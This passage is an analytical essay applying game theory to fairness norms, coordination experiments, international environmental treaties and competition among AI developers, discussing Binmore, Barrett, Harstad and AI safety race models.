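It can still make a difference when circumstances change. Miller and Zissimos (2021), in *Without liberty and justice, what extremes to expect?*, consider an innovation that mainly benefits Adam. Suppose the indices have become equal, and the innovation then doubles every gain open to Adam without changing Eve's. Under the existing indices, both now gain about 8.9, so Eve shares in the improvement. But the new Nash solution gives Adam 14.1 and Eve 7.1. As the indices adjust, Eve falls back to 7.1, which is what she gained before the innovation. Miller and Zissimos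 compare her to people in Britain whom technical progress has left behind.

### Parties with no power to disrupt

A party whose cooperation nobody needs does badly under these rules. Suppose the indices are again 1 and 2, but Adam could get 8 without Eve. The egalitarian rule now gives her 3.0 instead of 8.9, although the indices still favour her two to one. If Adam could get the full 10 alone, the only point on the curve he would accept gives her nothing, however high her index.

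This is an old difficulty for theories that base morality on mutual advantage. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, says that such theories must explain why people who don't care about each other's interests should not exploit those weaker than themselves. Seabright suggests that this may help explain why so many societies between the foragers and modern times were highly unequal. A discontented forager could leave the band, and a modern industrial worker cannot do the job properly in chains. Slaves in the societies between could not leave, so an arrangement could last even if it gave them very little.

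Miller and Zissimos retell a story about Genghis Khan's conquest of Kansou in China. One of his generals proposed killing the inhabitants and turning their land into pasture for the cavalry, but a counsellor saved them by listing the taxes they would pay each year if they lived. Binmore calls a social contract "neofeudal" when a boss or an elite makes the collective decisions. Most people would not call such a contract fair, but Miller and Zissimos point out that it can meet all of Binmore's conditions, since it can be stable, efficient, and fair by the standards of that society's own power relations.

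Rawls meant the veil of ignorance to remove the influence of status. Ślepowroński (2025), in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, observes that Binmore brings it back through the status quo and the social indices. Binmore can reply that he is describing how fairness works and that ignoring power does not abolish it. This reply is consistent, but it offers nothing to people with no bargaining power, such as young children or people not yet born. To protect them, a designer has to find powerful parties who care about them. Weak parties who can act for themselves are better off with something to withhold, such as a vote or a right to leave.

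### Whether people really choose this way

The economist Robert Sugden, commenting on Binmore's lecture, doubted that the original position has much to do with real conventions. He describes two drivers approaching a crossroads from opposite directions, one wanting to go straight ahead and the other to turn across the first driver's path. On Binmore's account, Sugden says, each driver would imagine a bargain behind the veil, compare the two drivers' utilities, and give way if the bargain required it.

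In Sugden's experience, the driver who arrives first goes first, and when both roads have queues the drivers take turns. Sugden follows this rule because he expects others to. He thinks breaking it is unfair, since everyone relies on it and a breach harms those who keep it. He thinks the rule probably spread because it is easy to learn, use and carry over to new situations, and none of these explanations requires an imagined bargain.

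Binmore agrees that social norms usually develop gradually through cultural evolution. He disagrees with Sugden's view that fairness norms are nothing special, and insists that Rawls and Harsanyi identified something real about how these norms work. He also rejects the charge that he switches between evolution and ideal rationality when it suits him. He says that trial and error leads to Nash equilibria, as reasoning does, so a theorist can use reasoning to predict where trial and error will end. He accepts that this method is speculative.

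The reply explains why drivers need not calculate anything, but it does not show that the original position predicts the rule they follow. First come, first served passes a simple version of the veil test, because before setting out each driver has about the same chance of arriving first. But people bargaining behind a veil would probably also give some priority to a driver in a great hurry, which the rule does not do. Sugden explains this convention better, though his account is less useful for a one-off division in which no simple rule has had time to spread.

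Binmore's best evidence comes from psychologists who found that people dividing a surplus tend to make each person's gain proportional to that person's worth, much as Aristotle had said. This is the egalitarian formula with "worth" in place of the social index. But the formula makes a prediction only when the indices are known in advance, because a researcher who can choose them afterwards can fit it to any efficient division in which both people gain. Binmore acknowledges that the psychologists had no theory of how worth depends on the situation.

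He does offer a way to test whether all fairness norms share one structure. If they do, they should respond in the same direction everywhere to need, ability, effort and social status. He predicts, for example, that people will always think it fair for someone of high status to receive a smaller share than someone of lower status. This fits awkwardly with his example of the poor relation at an eighteenth-century dinner table, who would be in trouble for taking too much of a favourite dish.

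Binmore also relies on anthropological evidence that foraging peoples as far apart as Greenland and the Kalahari share food, especially meat, on markedly equal terms. He infers that the disposition to do so is part of human nature. Ślepowroński replies that foraging societies are more varied than this suggests and that most surviving ones live where farming is difficult. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found that foragers have to work constantly to stop individuals from dominating the group. This effort should be less necessary if fairness came naturally.

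Binmore's book suggests that fairness evolved for situations in which people could not bargain face to face. Seabright doubts that foragers who were so often unable to bargain could have watched each other closely enough to enforce cooperation. If they did watch each other that closely, he argues, they could have bargained openly. Fairness would then have been unnecessary, because someone who bargained for himself would have done better than someone who imagined being another person. Seabright underestimates how much time fairness saves. People who see each other every day still cannot negotiate over every portion of food, and if they meet only occasionally to bargain, they cannot foresee every case.

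### Using fairness on a larger scale

Binmore says that the human sense of fairness did not evolve to organise a nation state. As an example of an instinct applied where it does not fit, he cites the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, who watched an inexperienced young jackdaw go through all the motions of bathing on a marble-topped table. Binmore still hopes that people can use the original position for large reforms, provided that they use it as they do in small matters and, in particular, accept the social indices that people already have.

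Ślepowroński argues that Binmore undermines his own programme. Binmore warns repeatedly against generalising from small, close-knit groups to whole societies, then recommends it without showing that the result would be stable. Nearly all his examples come from societies that eat their food within a few days of finding it. Their way of sharing could be very inefficient in a society that stores food and invests for the future. Binmore would then have to explain why people should give up some prosperity for more fairness, and he offers no way to compare the two.

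Binmore also barely compares fairness with other ways of choosing an equilibrium. Ślepowroński lists hierarchy, markets, law, reputation and established convention, all of which coordinate people on a larger scale than a foraging band. He also raises the philosopher Cyril Hédoin's worry that people may stop respecting their ideas of fairness once they learn that these ideas reflect old power relations. Binmore's theory, which is meant to encourage the use of fairness, could therefore weaken it.

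The missing comparison is the strongest of these criticisms. Ślepowroński goes further when he contrasts fairness with the balance of power and deterrence that he sees between states. Binmore claimed only that fairness helps people choose among ways of balancing power, not that it could overcome power, so evidence that states respond to threats does not refute him. Ślepowroński's own modest proposal is to use fairness norms in local groups whose members make similar comparisons between people, and to leave larger tasks to markets, hierarchies and other institutions. A group's size does not settle whether it fits this description, because a large body can have few members who deal with each other regularly, and a small group can have members from cultures with very different ideas of who deserves what.

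### Picking a rule

A designer can start by ruling out divisions that would not last. Each party must do better than it could without the agreement, and a party with a smaller share has to be more patient to keep to it. Suppose that in Binmore's Prisoner's Dilemma Eve has to pay Adam half a point after every round in which both cooperate. Her payoff from cooperation falls from 2 to 1.5, so the minimum discount factor she needs to keep cooperating rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while Adam's minimum falls to 1/4. If the two are equally patient, this division makes Eve more likely than Adam to break the agreement.

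An equal split is the easiest rule to state and check. It suits parties in similar positions who can measure their gains in the same unit. A party that contributes much more than the others, or could do nearly as well alone, will probably refuse it.

A proportional split can satisfy such a party, but the parties must agree on what the shares are proportional to. Suppose two farmers have 12 hours of water to divide. One dug three quarters of the canal but owns only a third of the land. He gets 9 hours if they divide the water by work and 4 if they divide it by land.

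Precedent avoids this argument, because the parties can repeat what they did last time without agreeing on why it was right. It also preserves the balance of power that existed when they first did it, so a party that has since grown stronger is likely to challenge it. A focal rule, such as taking turns or first come, first served, works well when decisions are frequent and nobody has time to discuss them, and breaches of it are easy to see. But it ignores differences in need, which matters more as the stakes rise.

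Binmore advises that nobody will accept a reform as fair if its costs and benefits seem unfair by established habit and custom. The safest choice is therefore usually a rule the parties already use with each other for something similar. It also helps to agree on the rule early. Seabright notes that people naturally suspect anyone who proposes a rule of trying to benefit from it. They have less reason for suspicion if nobody yet knows who will benefit, as when foragers agree to share before they look for food.

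The sign of failure is that each party insists on a different rule and sincerely calls it fair. Binmore's Meeting Game, which Ślepowroński reproduces, shows how this can happen even when the parties' indices are equal. Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. The table shows three of the places.

| Place | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Argument for it |
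|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 26 | Both gain 24 compared with not meeting |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | The product of their gains is largest |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | The sum of their payoffs is largest |

Eve can defend place 6 because it gives them equal gains, and Adam can defend place 8 because it produces the most in total. Both principles are respectable, but each favours the person using it. If both hold out, they end up with 4 and 2, far less than either would get at their least preferred of the three places. Arguing further about principles may only harden their positions, but if they meet regularly, they can alternate between places 6 and 8. Adam then averages 34 and Eve 22, the same as if they always met at place 7.

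## Getting the parties to join and to move first

An arrangement that every party would keep once it was running may still never start. A party may fear being the only one to change its behaviour, or it may expect the others to go ahead and prefer to benefit without joining. Reassurance that others will contribute helps with the fear of moving alone, but it can make free riding worse, because a party that is sure of the others' contributions has less reason to make its own.

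### Why a promise proves nothing

Suppose Adam and Eve both keep playing hawk in the Stag Hunt. They get 2 each, and would get 4 each if both switched to dove. Before the next round, Adam tells Eve that he will play dove and urges her to do the same.

Binmore argues that she learns nothing from Adam's promise to play dove. If he means to keep it, he gets 4 when she plays dove and 0 when she plays hawk. If he means to play hawk, he gets 3 when she plays dove and 2 when she plays hawk. He wants her to play dove in both cases, so he would make the same promise whatever he planned. He could plan to play hawk without being a swindler, because he may hope for cooperation but doubt that he can persuade her, and play hawk to protect himself.

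Eve therefore has to judge from other evidence whether Adam is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate, which is when playing dove becomes worth the risk. Adam is in the same position, so both may stay where they are even though both would welcome the change. Binmore concludes only that "trust cannot be taken on trust", not that trust is irrational. He wants reformers to find out when trusting people makes sense and to create more of those situations.

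Promises are more informative when a liar has nothing to gain. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990, and *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reviews the experiments that tested it. In one common version of the Stag Hunt, the safe choice pays 800 whatever the other player does, while the risky choice pays 1,000 if both take it and nothing otherwise. A player who intends to play safe gains nothing by misleading the other. Two experiments supported Aumann's view that talk works better with payoffs like these. When Russell Cooper and colleagues used these payoffs in 1992, players often failed to coordinate if they couldn't talk, failed less often if one of them could send a message, and never failed if both could.

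A designer can apply this result by removing the gain from deception. If playing hawk against dove paid 2 instead of 3, Adam would gain nothing by misleading Eve. The probability that the other will cooperate, which each needs for cooperating to be worthwhile, would also fall from two thirds to one half.

Adam can make his promise to play dove believable by leaving a deposit with a third party. Suppose the deposit is worth more than 2 to him, and he forfeits it if he plays hawk. Dove is then his best choice whatever Eve does. Eve can see this, so dove becomes her best reply, and she doesn't need to leave a deposit of her own. This works provided that both of them expect the third party to keep the deposit if Adam breaks his word.

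### When the lowest effort decides

The fear of moving alone grows with the size of the group. The best-known evidence comes from a game that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil introduced in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each player chooses an effort level from 1 to 7, and earns, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest level anyone chose) − 0.10 × (the player's own level).

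Each player earns $1.30 if everybody chooses 7 and $0.70 if everybody chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Any level is an equilibrium if everybody chooses it, since going higher alone wastes effort and going lower reduces the minimum.

A player who thinks the lowest choice among the others will be either 7 or 1 should choose 7 over 1 only if she thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that all of them will choose 7. With one partner, that means the partner has to be at least 50 percent likely to choose 7. With 15 others who choose independently, each has to be more than 95 percent likely to choose 7.

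*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) reports that the original experiment had seven sessions, each with 14 to 16 people. By the tenth round, the lowest choice in every session was 1, and 72 percent of the players were choosing it, but pairs who stayed together almost always ended up at 7. Large groups could also reach 7 when the experimenters removed the charge for effort above the minimum. When the charge came back, the groups fell back to the bottom, including those that had just had some success.

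Brandts and Cooper studied how a group could recover from this kind of failure. They put subjects into "firms" of four employees, who chose effort levels of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and received a bonus that depended on the lowest effort in their firm. For ten rounds the bonus was small, and 45 of the 58 firms ended with a minimum effort of zero. The experimenters then raised the bonus in most of the firms. Of the 38 failing firms that got an increase, 15 had all four employees at 40 ten rounds later, and 11 still had a minimum of zero. Firms whose bonus stayed the same showed no improvement.

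The size of the increase made little difference. The largest bonus brought 7 of 24 failing firms to full effort, compared with 8 of 14 for the two smaller increases together. When the experimenters later cut the bonus in 19 firms, 10 kept the same minimum effort. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase worked mainly as a signal for all the employees to try again at the same moment. This helps explain why a temporary incentive could have a lasting effect. It isn't a complete explanation, because other experiments in Devetag and Ortmann's survey found that a more attractive reward for success did improve coordination.

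Recovery also depended on how much employees could see of each other's effort. In this experiment they saw all four effort levels after each round. In a related one, Brandts and Cooper showed them only the minimum, and far fewer firms recovered. If one employee of four holds back, the minimum is the same as if nobody had tried, so the other three cannot tell that they nearly succeeded. Firms with more employees who responded strongly at the start tended to do better. Waiting another ten rounds before raising the bonus made the early movers more likely to give up.

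### Making the first move safer

One remedy is to begin with a small step that the parties can reverse. Suppose Adam and Eve first play the Stag Hunt for a tenth of the usual stakes. Eve is equally likely to play dove or hawk in this trial, and she will play dove in the full game if both of them did so in the trial and hawk otherwise. If Adam plays dove in the trial and then copies Eve's trial move in the full game, he expects 0.2 from the trial and 3 from the full game, or 3.2 in total. If he plays hawk in both, he expects 0.25 from the trial and 2 from the full game, or 2.25 in total. Adam therefore does better to play dove in the trial, although he would do better to play hawk if they played only the full game at the same odds.

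Reducing the stakes doesn't change the two-thirds threshold, because every payoff shrinks in proportion. A low-stakes trial helps because Adam risks little and learns what Eve will do before he risks more. Such a trial is less informative in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where Eve has a reason to cooperate while the stakes are low and then cheat once they are high.

Laboratory groups have also built up cooperation gradually. When van Huyck and two colleagues gave players 101 effort levels instead of 7, the players tended to creep towards the better outcomes. The experiment also had twice as many rounds, so the finer steps may not be the only cause. Roberto Weber built up large groups one member at a time and told each newcomer how well the group had done so far. Groups that had learned to cooperate when small could keep cooperating as they grew. An arrangement that starts with a few parties who already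 deal with each other may therefore be more likely to succeed than one that starts with everybody.

Charging people to take part can have a similar effect. In two experiments, players either bid for the right to play or paid a fixed fee, and coordination failure disappeared. Someone who pays a lot to enter is unlikely to be planning for the worst outcome, and the other players can infer this without being told.

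A public announcement tells everybody when to move, as it did when Swedish drivers changed sides of the road, but people must also expect each other to act on it. Binmore doubts that a similar call by the Ugandan government would have worked among the Ik, whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described as deeply distrustful of each other. According to Devetag and Ortmann, players in experiments who received a recommendation to make the risky choice reached the better equilibrium whether the recommendation was common knowledge or only "almost" common knowledge. This fits Binmore's view that a convention can work without common knowledge in the strict sense.

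Parties can also write an agreement that takes effect only once enough of them have signed. Suppose Adam and Eve sign a treaty to play dove that binds neither of them until both have signed. If Eve signs, Adam gets 4 by signing and 2 by refusing. If she doesn't, he gets 2 either way, so he risks nothing by signing first. Once the treaty is in force, each has good reason to expect the other to play dove, and dove is the best reply to dove.

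Devetag and Ortmann conclude from this evidence that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Their survey supports that conclusion better for the laboratory than for the outside world. The subjects in these experiments usually agreed on which outcome was best, and each gained equally from it. Devetag and Ortmann also criticise the field for paying little attention to whether its results hold in the real world. The experiments also concern people who want to cooperate if the others do, and none of these remedies is enough for a party that would rather let the others cooperate without it.

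### Staying out of a treaty

No government can be forced to join a treaty, and most treaties allow members to leave. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett explains that environmental treaties must therefore be self-enforcing. If countries succeed in protecting a shared resource, each can do even better by leaving the work to the others.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a simple model to work out how many countries will join. Suppose there are ten identical countries. A country that cuts its pollution, or abates, gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1, at a cost to itself of 2.5. If all ten abate, each gets 10 − 2.5, or 7.5. But whatever the others do, a country's own abatement costs it 2.5 and brings it a benefit of only 1.

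The countries first decide whether to join the treaty. The members then choose together whether to abate, and the outsiders choose separately. An outsider never abates. The members abate only if there are at least three of them, since two members would each spend 2.5 to receive 2. The table shows the resulting payoffs.

| Number of members | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff | What a member would get by leaving |
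|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 7.5 | none outside | 9 |

Only a treaty with three members is both effective and stable. If one of the three left, the other two would stop abating, and the one that left would get nothing instead of 0.5. A treaty with four members is unstable because if one left, the other three would keep abating, and the one that left would get 3 instead of 1.5. No outsider wants to become the fourth member, since its payoff would fall from 3 to 1.5. The ten countries end up with 22.5 in total, out of a possible 75. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of the cost of abating to the benefit it brings each country, which is 2.5 here.

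The treaty could not believably require all ten countries to join before it takes effect. That condition is meant to leave each country a choice between 7.5 and nothing. But if nine have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine would still get 6.5 each by going ahead, so they have good reason to drop the condition, and the tenth can expect 9. An entry threshold of three is believable because two countries would be better off doing nothing than going ahead alone. Barrett notes that most treaties attract more members than their thresholds require, and infers that the thresholds usually help countries coordinate rather than deter free riding.

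Repeating the game doesn't remove the problem, although by the folk theorem any number of patient countries could sustain full cooperation. Suppose all ten have been abating and one stops for a round. As a penalty, it has to abate alone for a round, which gives each of the other nine 1. If they forgave it and all ten resumed abating at once, each would get 7.5, so they would agree to drop the penalty. If there were only three countries in the world, the two victims would each get 0.5 from forgiving and 1 from punishing, so they would punish. With four countries, each victim would get 1.5 from forgiving, so the threat would fail and the limit is again three.

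Barrett concludes that self-enforcing treaties can achieve full cooperation among many countries only when the gains are small. If abating cost 9.5 units in the example, a treaty with all ten countries would be stable, because the other nine would lose by continuing to abate after one left. But each member would gain only half a unit from the treaty.

Real treaties often have far more than three members, so the model is missing something. It assumes that countries are identical and that each abates fully or not at all. The three-member limit also depends on members being free to renegotiate a penalty. If the prevailing convention discouraged proposals to renegotiate, as in Safronov and Strulovici's model, a larger treaty might survive.

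*On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) describes another way a large treaty might hold together. Countries that expect to negotiate new emission limits soon will put off investing in clean energy, because a country that has already invested can cut emissions more cheaply and will have to accept a tighter limit. Short treaties are therefore bad for everybody. If a country that others expected to join stays out, the members may still sign a short treaty and wait for it to join. The absent country then suffers from the lack of investment too, which gives it a reason to join from the start. Harstad notes that this depends on the timing. In a version where short treaties do not discourage investment, the stable coalition is small again.

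### Making it costly to stay out

Members can also change an outsider's payoff directly. In the ten-country example, leaving a complete treaty raises a country's payoff from 7.5 to 9. If the members restrict trade with outsiders so that each outsider loses 1.5, a country that leaves also gets 7.5, so no member gains by leaving. A loss greater than 1.5 makes membership strictly better.

This works only if the members are willing to impose the loss. Restricting trade usually hurts both sides, so nine members may prefer to keep trading with a country that has left. The threat is much more credible if the restriction benefits those who impose it, for example by protecting their own factories from competitors who don't have to abate.

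A small coalition may also be unable to hurt outsiders enough to make them join. Suppose each member that restricts trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.3. The table shows the outsider's payoff from staying out and from joining.

| Members already in | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

With three members the outsiders stay out, as before, but once there are more than five, every outsider wants to join. The trade restrictions have turned a free-rider problem into something like a Stag Hunt, with one stable outcome at three members and another at ten. An entry threshold is now useful. If the treaty takes effect only when seven countries have signed, nobody loses by signing early, and the others join after the seventh signs.

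The example leaves out retaliation. Hagen and Schneider (2021) studied what happens when outsiders impose tariffs in return, and found a similar tipping point. Trade sanctions made membership less attractive in small coalitions and more attractive in large ones, so they are useful only after many countries have joined. Even then, the world as a whole may be worse off, because the lost trade can outweigh the environmental gain. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in how much environmental damage they suffer. Depending on these differences, the threat of an embargo could secure everyone's participation or be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

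### The Montreal and Kyoto protocols

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used almost all of these devices. Under Article 16, it could take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986, had ratified it. It entered into force at the beginning of 1989. Article 4 required members to ban first imports of the chemicals from countries outside the treaty and then exports to them. Members later set up a fund to help poorer countries with the cost. Nearly every country joined.

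Barrett regards the trade measures as crucial. Without them, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, making the members' own bans less effective. Members therefore had a selfish reason to apply the measures, which made the threat credible. He also argues that the benefits of a ban were so unusually large compared with the cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. For those countries, the game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma. The harder task was to bring in the poorer countries and to stop production from moving. Because the treaty combined favourable payoffs, trade measures and money, its success doesn't show how much the trade measures would have achieved alone.

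Delegates at ozone meetings suggested the Montreal Protocol as a model for the climate negotiations at Kyoto in 1997. The Kyoto Protocol resembled Montreal in several ways, but Barrett points out that Kyoto had no mechanism to deter free riding. Harstad reports that only 37 countries ended up committed to reducing emissions, and that one of them, Canada, withdrew in 2011. Canada faced no trade restrictions for leaving.

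Kyoto had an entry threshold of 55 ratifications, including developed countries responsible for 55 percent of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which produced more than a third of those emissions, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. The treaty then needed Russia to reach the threshold. Russia ratified in 2004 after long hesitation, and the treaty entered into force the following year. The threshold protected countries that ratified early from being bound alone, but it also gave Russia a veto and did not get the United States to join.

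### The Paris Agreement and the depth of cooperation

The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead lets each government set its own pledge, which the others review, and almost every country joined. The agreement needed 55 countries with 55 percent of world emissions to take effect, and it reached that threshold in less than a year. A country that misses its target faces no penalty. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the other members did not restrict trade with it in response.

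Harstad discusses why modest agreements attract more members. In a standard model he presents, members choose how much to cut their emissions, and each extra unit is more expensive than the last. With suitable units, a cut of x beyond what a country would do anyway costs it x²/2 and gives every other country a benefit of x. The members' joint gain is largest if each cuts one unit for every other member, so three members would cut 2 units each and ten would cut 9.

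No more than three countries will join such a treaty. With ten members, each would gain 9 × 9 − 81/2, or 40.5. A country that left would make no cuts and still benefit from cuts of 8 units by each of the nine others, worth 72 in total. If the treaty instead required only two ninths of the ideal cut, whatever the number of members, ten countries would cut 2 units each, for a gain of 18 − 2, or 16. If one left, the other nine would cut 16/9 units each, which would also be worth 16 to the country that left, so it has no reason to leave.

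| Treaty | Members | Cut by each member | Total cut | Each member's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal cuts, stable membership | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Two ninths of the ideal cuts, stable membership | 10 | 2 | 20 | 16 |
| Ideal cuts by everyone, not stable | 10 | 9 | 90 | 40.5 |

The modest treaty does much better than the ambitious one that only three countries would join, but it still achieves less than a quarter of the cuts that would be best for everyone. Universal membership alone is therefore a poor measure of success.

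The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a similar argument about compliance in 1996, in reply to the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes. The Chayeses had observed that countries usually keep their treaties, even though few treaties authorise sanctions and members rarely impose them. They credited a norm that countries should honour their obligations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied, in a passage that Barrett quotes, that "states are avoiding deep cooperation" because they are unable or unwilling to bear the burden of enforcing it. Countries will almost always comply with a treaty that requires roughly what they would have done anyway, whether or not the treaty has any effect.

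To examine the dispute, Barrett assumed that the Chayeses were right and that every member always complies. His ten-country example already includes this assumption, yet only three countries join. He concludes that the main obstacle is getting countries to join, and that compliance largely follows once they do. The worst a member can do to the others is to behave as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to keep it from leaving is also strong enough to keep it from cheating. This assumes that the others can detect cheating as reliably as they can detect a withdrawal, which isn't true of every breach.

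Sanctions may be rare because the threat is credible and nobody tests it, or because countries would have acted the same way without the treaty. To decide between these explanations, an observer has to estimate what each country would have done without it. Even Montreal's good record is somewhat weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it appears, at least for the industrial countries that Barrett believes would have banned the chemicals anyway. The poorer countries' decision to join is better evidence that the treaty changed what governments did.

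### Climate clubs

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed combining deep emissions cuts with a penalty for staying out. Members of his "climate club" would adopt a common minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from nonmembers. The tariff serves the same purpose as the loss of 1.5 in the ten-country example. Because it would apply to all imports, not only those whose production causes emissions, governments could keep it simple and still impose a substantial penalty.

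No group of countries has tried Nordhaus's proposal. The Climate Club that the G7 promoted from 2022 began work at the end of 2023 with 36 members, but it is a forum for cooperation on cleaner industry, with no common carbon price or tariff on outsiders. A country gives up almost nothing by joining or by staying out, so the club's size is little evidence of whether the proposal would work.

The European Union's carbon border charge gives foreign governments some reason to price carbon themselves. Since January 2026, importers of certain goods, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser, have been liable for a charge on the emissions from producing them. They can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin, so a government that prices carbon can keep revenue that would otherwise go to the Union. The Union also has a reason to maintain the charge, because it protects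 European producers who pay for their emissions. In this respect the charge resembles the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol.

But the charge applies only to some of the goods that a country sells to Europe. For most countries these goods are a small part of the economy, so the loss from not pricing carbon is probably much smaller than the cost of deep cuts. The European Union also acts alone, and Hagen and Schneider's results suggest that trade measures work best when the coalition behind them is already large. Importers do not have to buy certificates for their 2026 imports until 2027, so it is too early to tell how far the charge will lead other governments to adopt carbon prices or to retaliate.

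## Conventions among AI developers

A handful of companies compete to build the most capable AI systems, and some of their leaders warn that these systems could cause a catastrophe. A company that slows down to make its systems safer may fall behind a rival that doesn't. No company can give orders to the others, and the United States government has so far encouraged them to regulate themselves. Any shared restraint must therefore be self-enforcing or get help from an outside enforcer.

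### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model of the problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds, 1 − e if another team's system succeeds, and 0 after any disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind whose system succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

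Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting when se/μ = 1/n, so

s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race is as likely as not to end in disaster.

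The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, which means that dropping every precaution is worth as much as the whole range of capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In these examples, the race is safer with fewer teams and less enmity, and more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. When everyone knows who is ahead, a team with a narrow lead has to cut its safety precautions almost to nothing to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend merging teams, building trust and, under some conditions, keeping capabilities secret.

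The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. The finding that information can hurt them concerns information about capability, not about whether a rival has kept a promise, so it is not an argument against inspectors. The model also gives every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes a disaster would affect all teams equally.

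### Promising to be safe

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when developers can promise each other to be careful. It builds on the race in an earlier paper, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which two developers work towards a large prize. Safe work costs extra and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work proceeds at a higher speed v, but with probability p the developer loses everything. If only one developer works safely, the other takes the whole prize unless it suffers that loss.

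Two unsafe developers reach the prize v times as fast as two safe ones but lose it with probability p. If the prize is much larger than any profit along the way, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe developer can take the whole prize from a safe one, so when developers copy whoever does best, safe work prevails without help only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v). When v is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. If p is between the two thresholds, both developers would prefer that both be safe, but they end up taking risks.

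Han and colleagues then let the developers agree in advance to be safe. The agreement applies only if both accept it. A developer that breaks it loses speed, and a partner that punishes the offender loses some speed too. A developer may also refuse to promise, and most of those who were willing to promise then take risks as well. In the simulations, developers who promise, keep their word and punish cheats dominate in the lower part of the range between 33 and 78 percent. Unsafe work there is usually less common than when developers can punish each other but cannot make agreements. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, some developers who promise and then cheat survive. Without any penalty, the promise would achieve nothing, because a cheat could take the whole prize from a partner that believed it.

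The freedom to refuse matters when risk is low, because developers who can punish all unsafe work with little loss to themselves suppress risk-taking that would have benefited them both. But the model includes only the developers' own gains and losses, and an AI disaster could also hurt people outside the race. The model also assumes that a punisher can slow down an offender directly, which a company has few lawful ways to do. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the offender's public reputation or using legal contracts. Contracts would bring in a court, so the developers would no longer be enforcing the arrangement by themselves.

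### When it pays to slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can respond to each other at any time. Each chooses how fast to advance its system, from a stop to top speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below top speed. Whenever the leading system is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

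In one example, a firm discounts future profit at 30 percent a year. Racing at top speed raises its profit by 20 percent a year, a racing rival lowers it by 10 percent a year, and safety research advances at half of top speed. If both firms stay level with safety research, their profits grow by 5 percent a year with no risk of disaster, and continuing forever is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4, times the firm's current annual profit. If both race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year until disaster strikes. With a constant disaster risk of λ a year, racing forever is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + λ) times current annual profit.

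The two are equal when λ is 5 percent. Below that, the firms cannot sustain a slower pace. Above 10 percent, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did. Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At 9 percent, for example, racing is worth 3.4 and slowing together is worth 4. But a firm that slows down alone doesn't get the 4, so, as in the Stag Hunt, each firm needs a reason to expect the other to slow down too.

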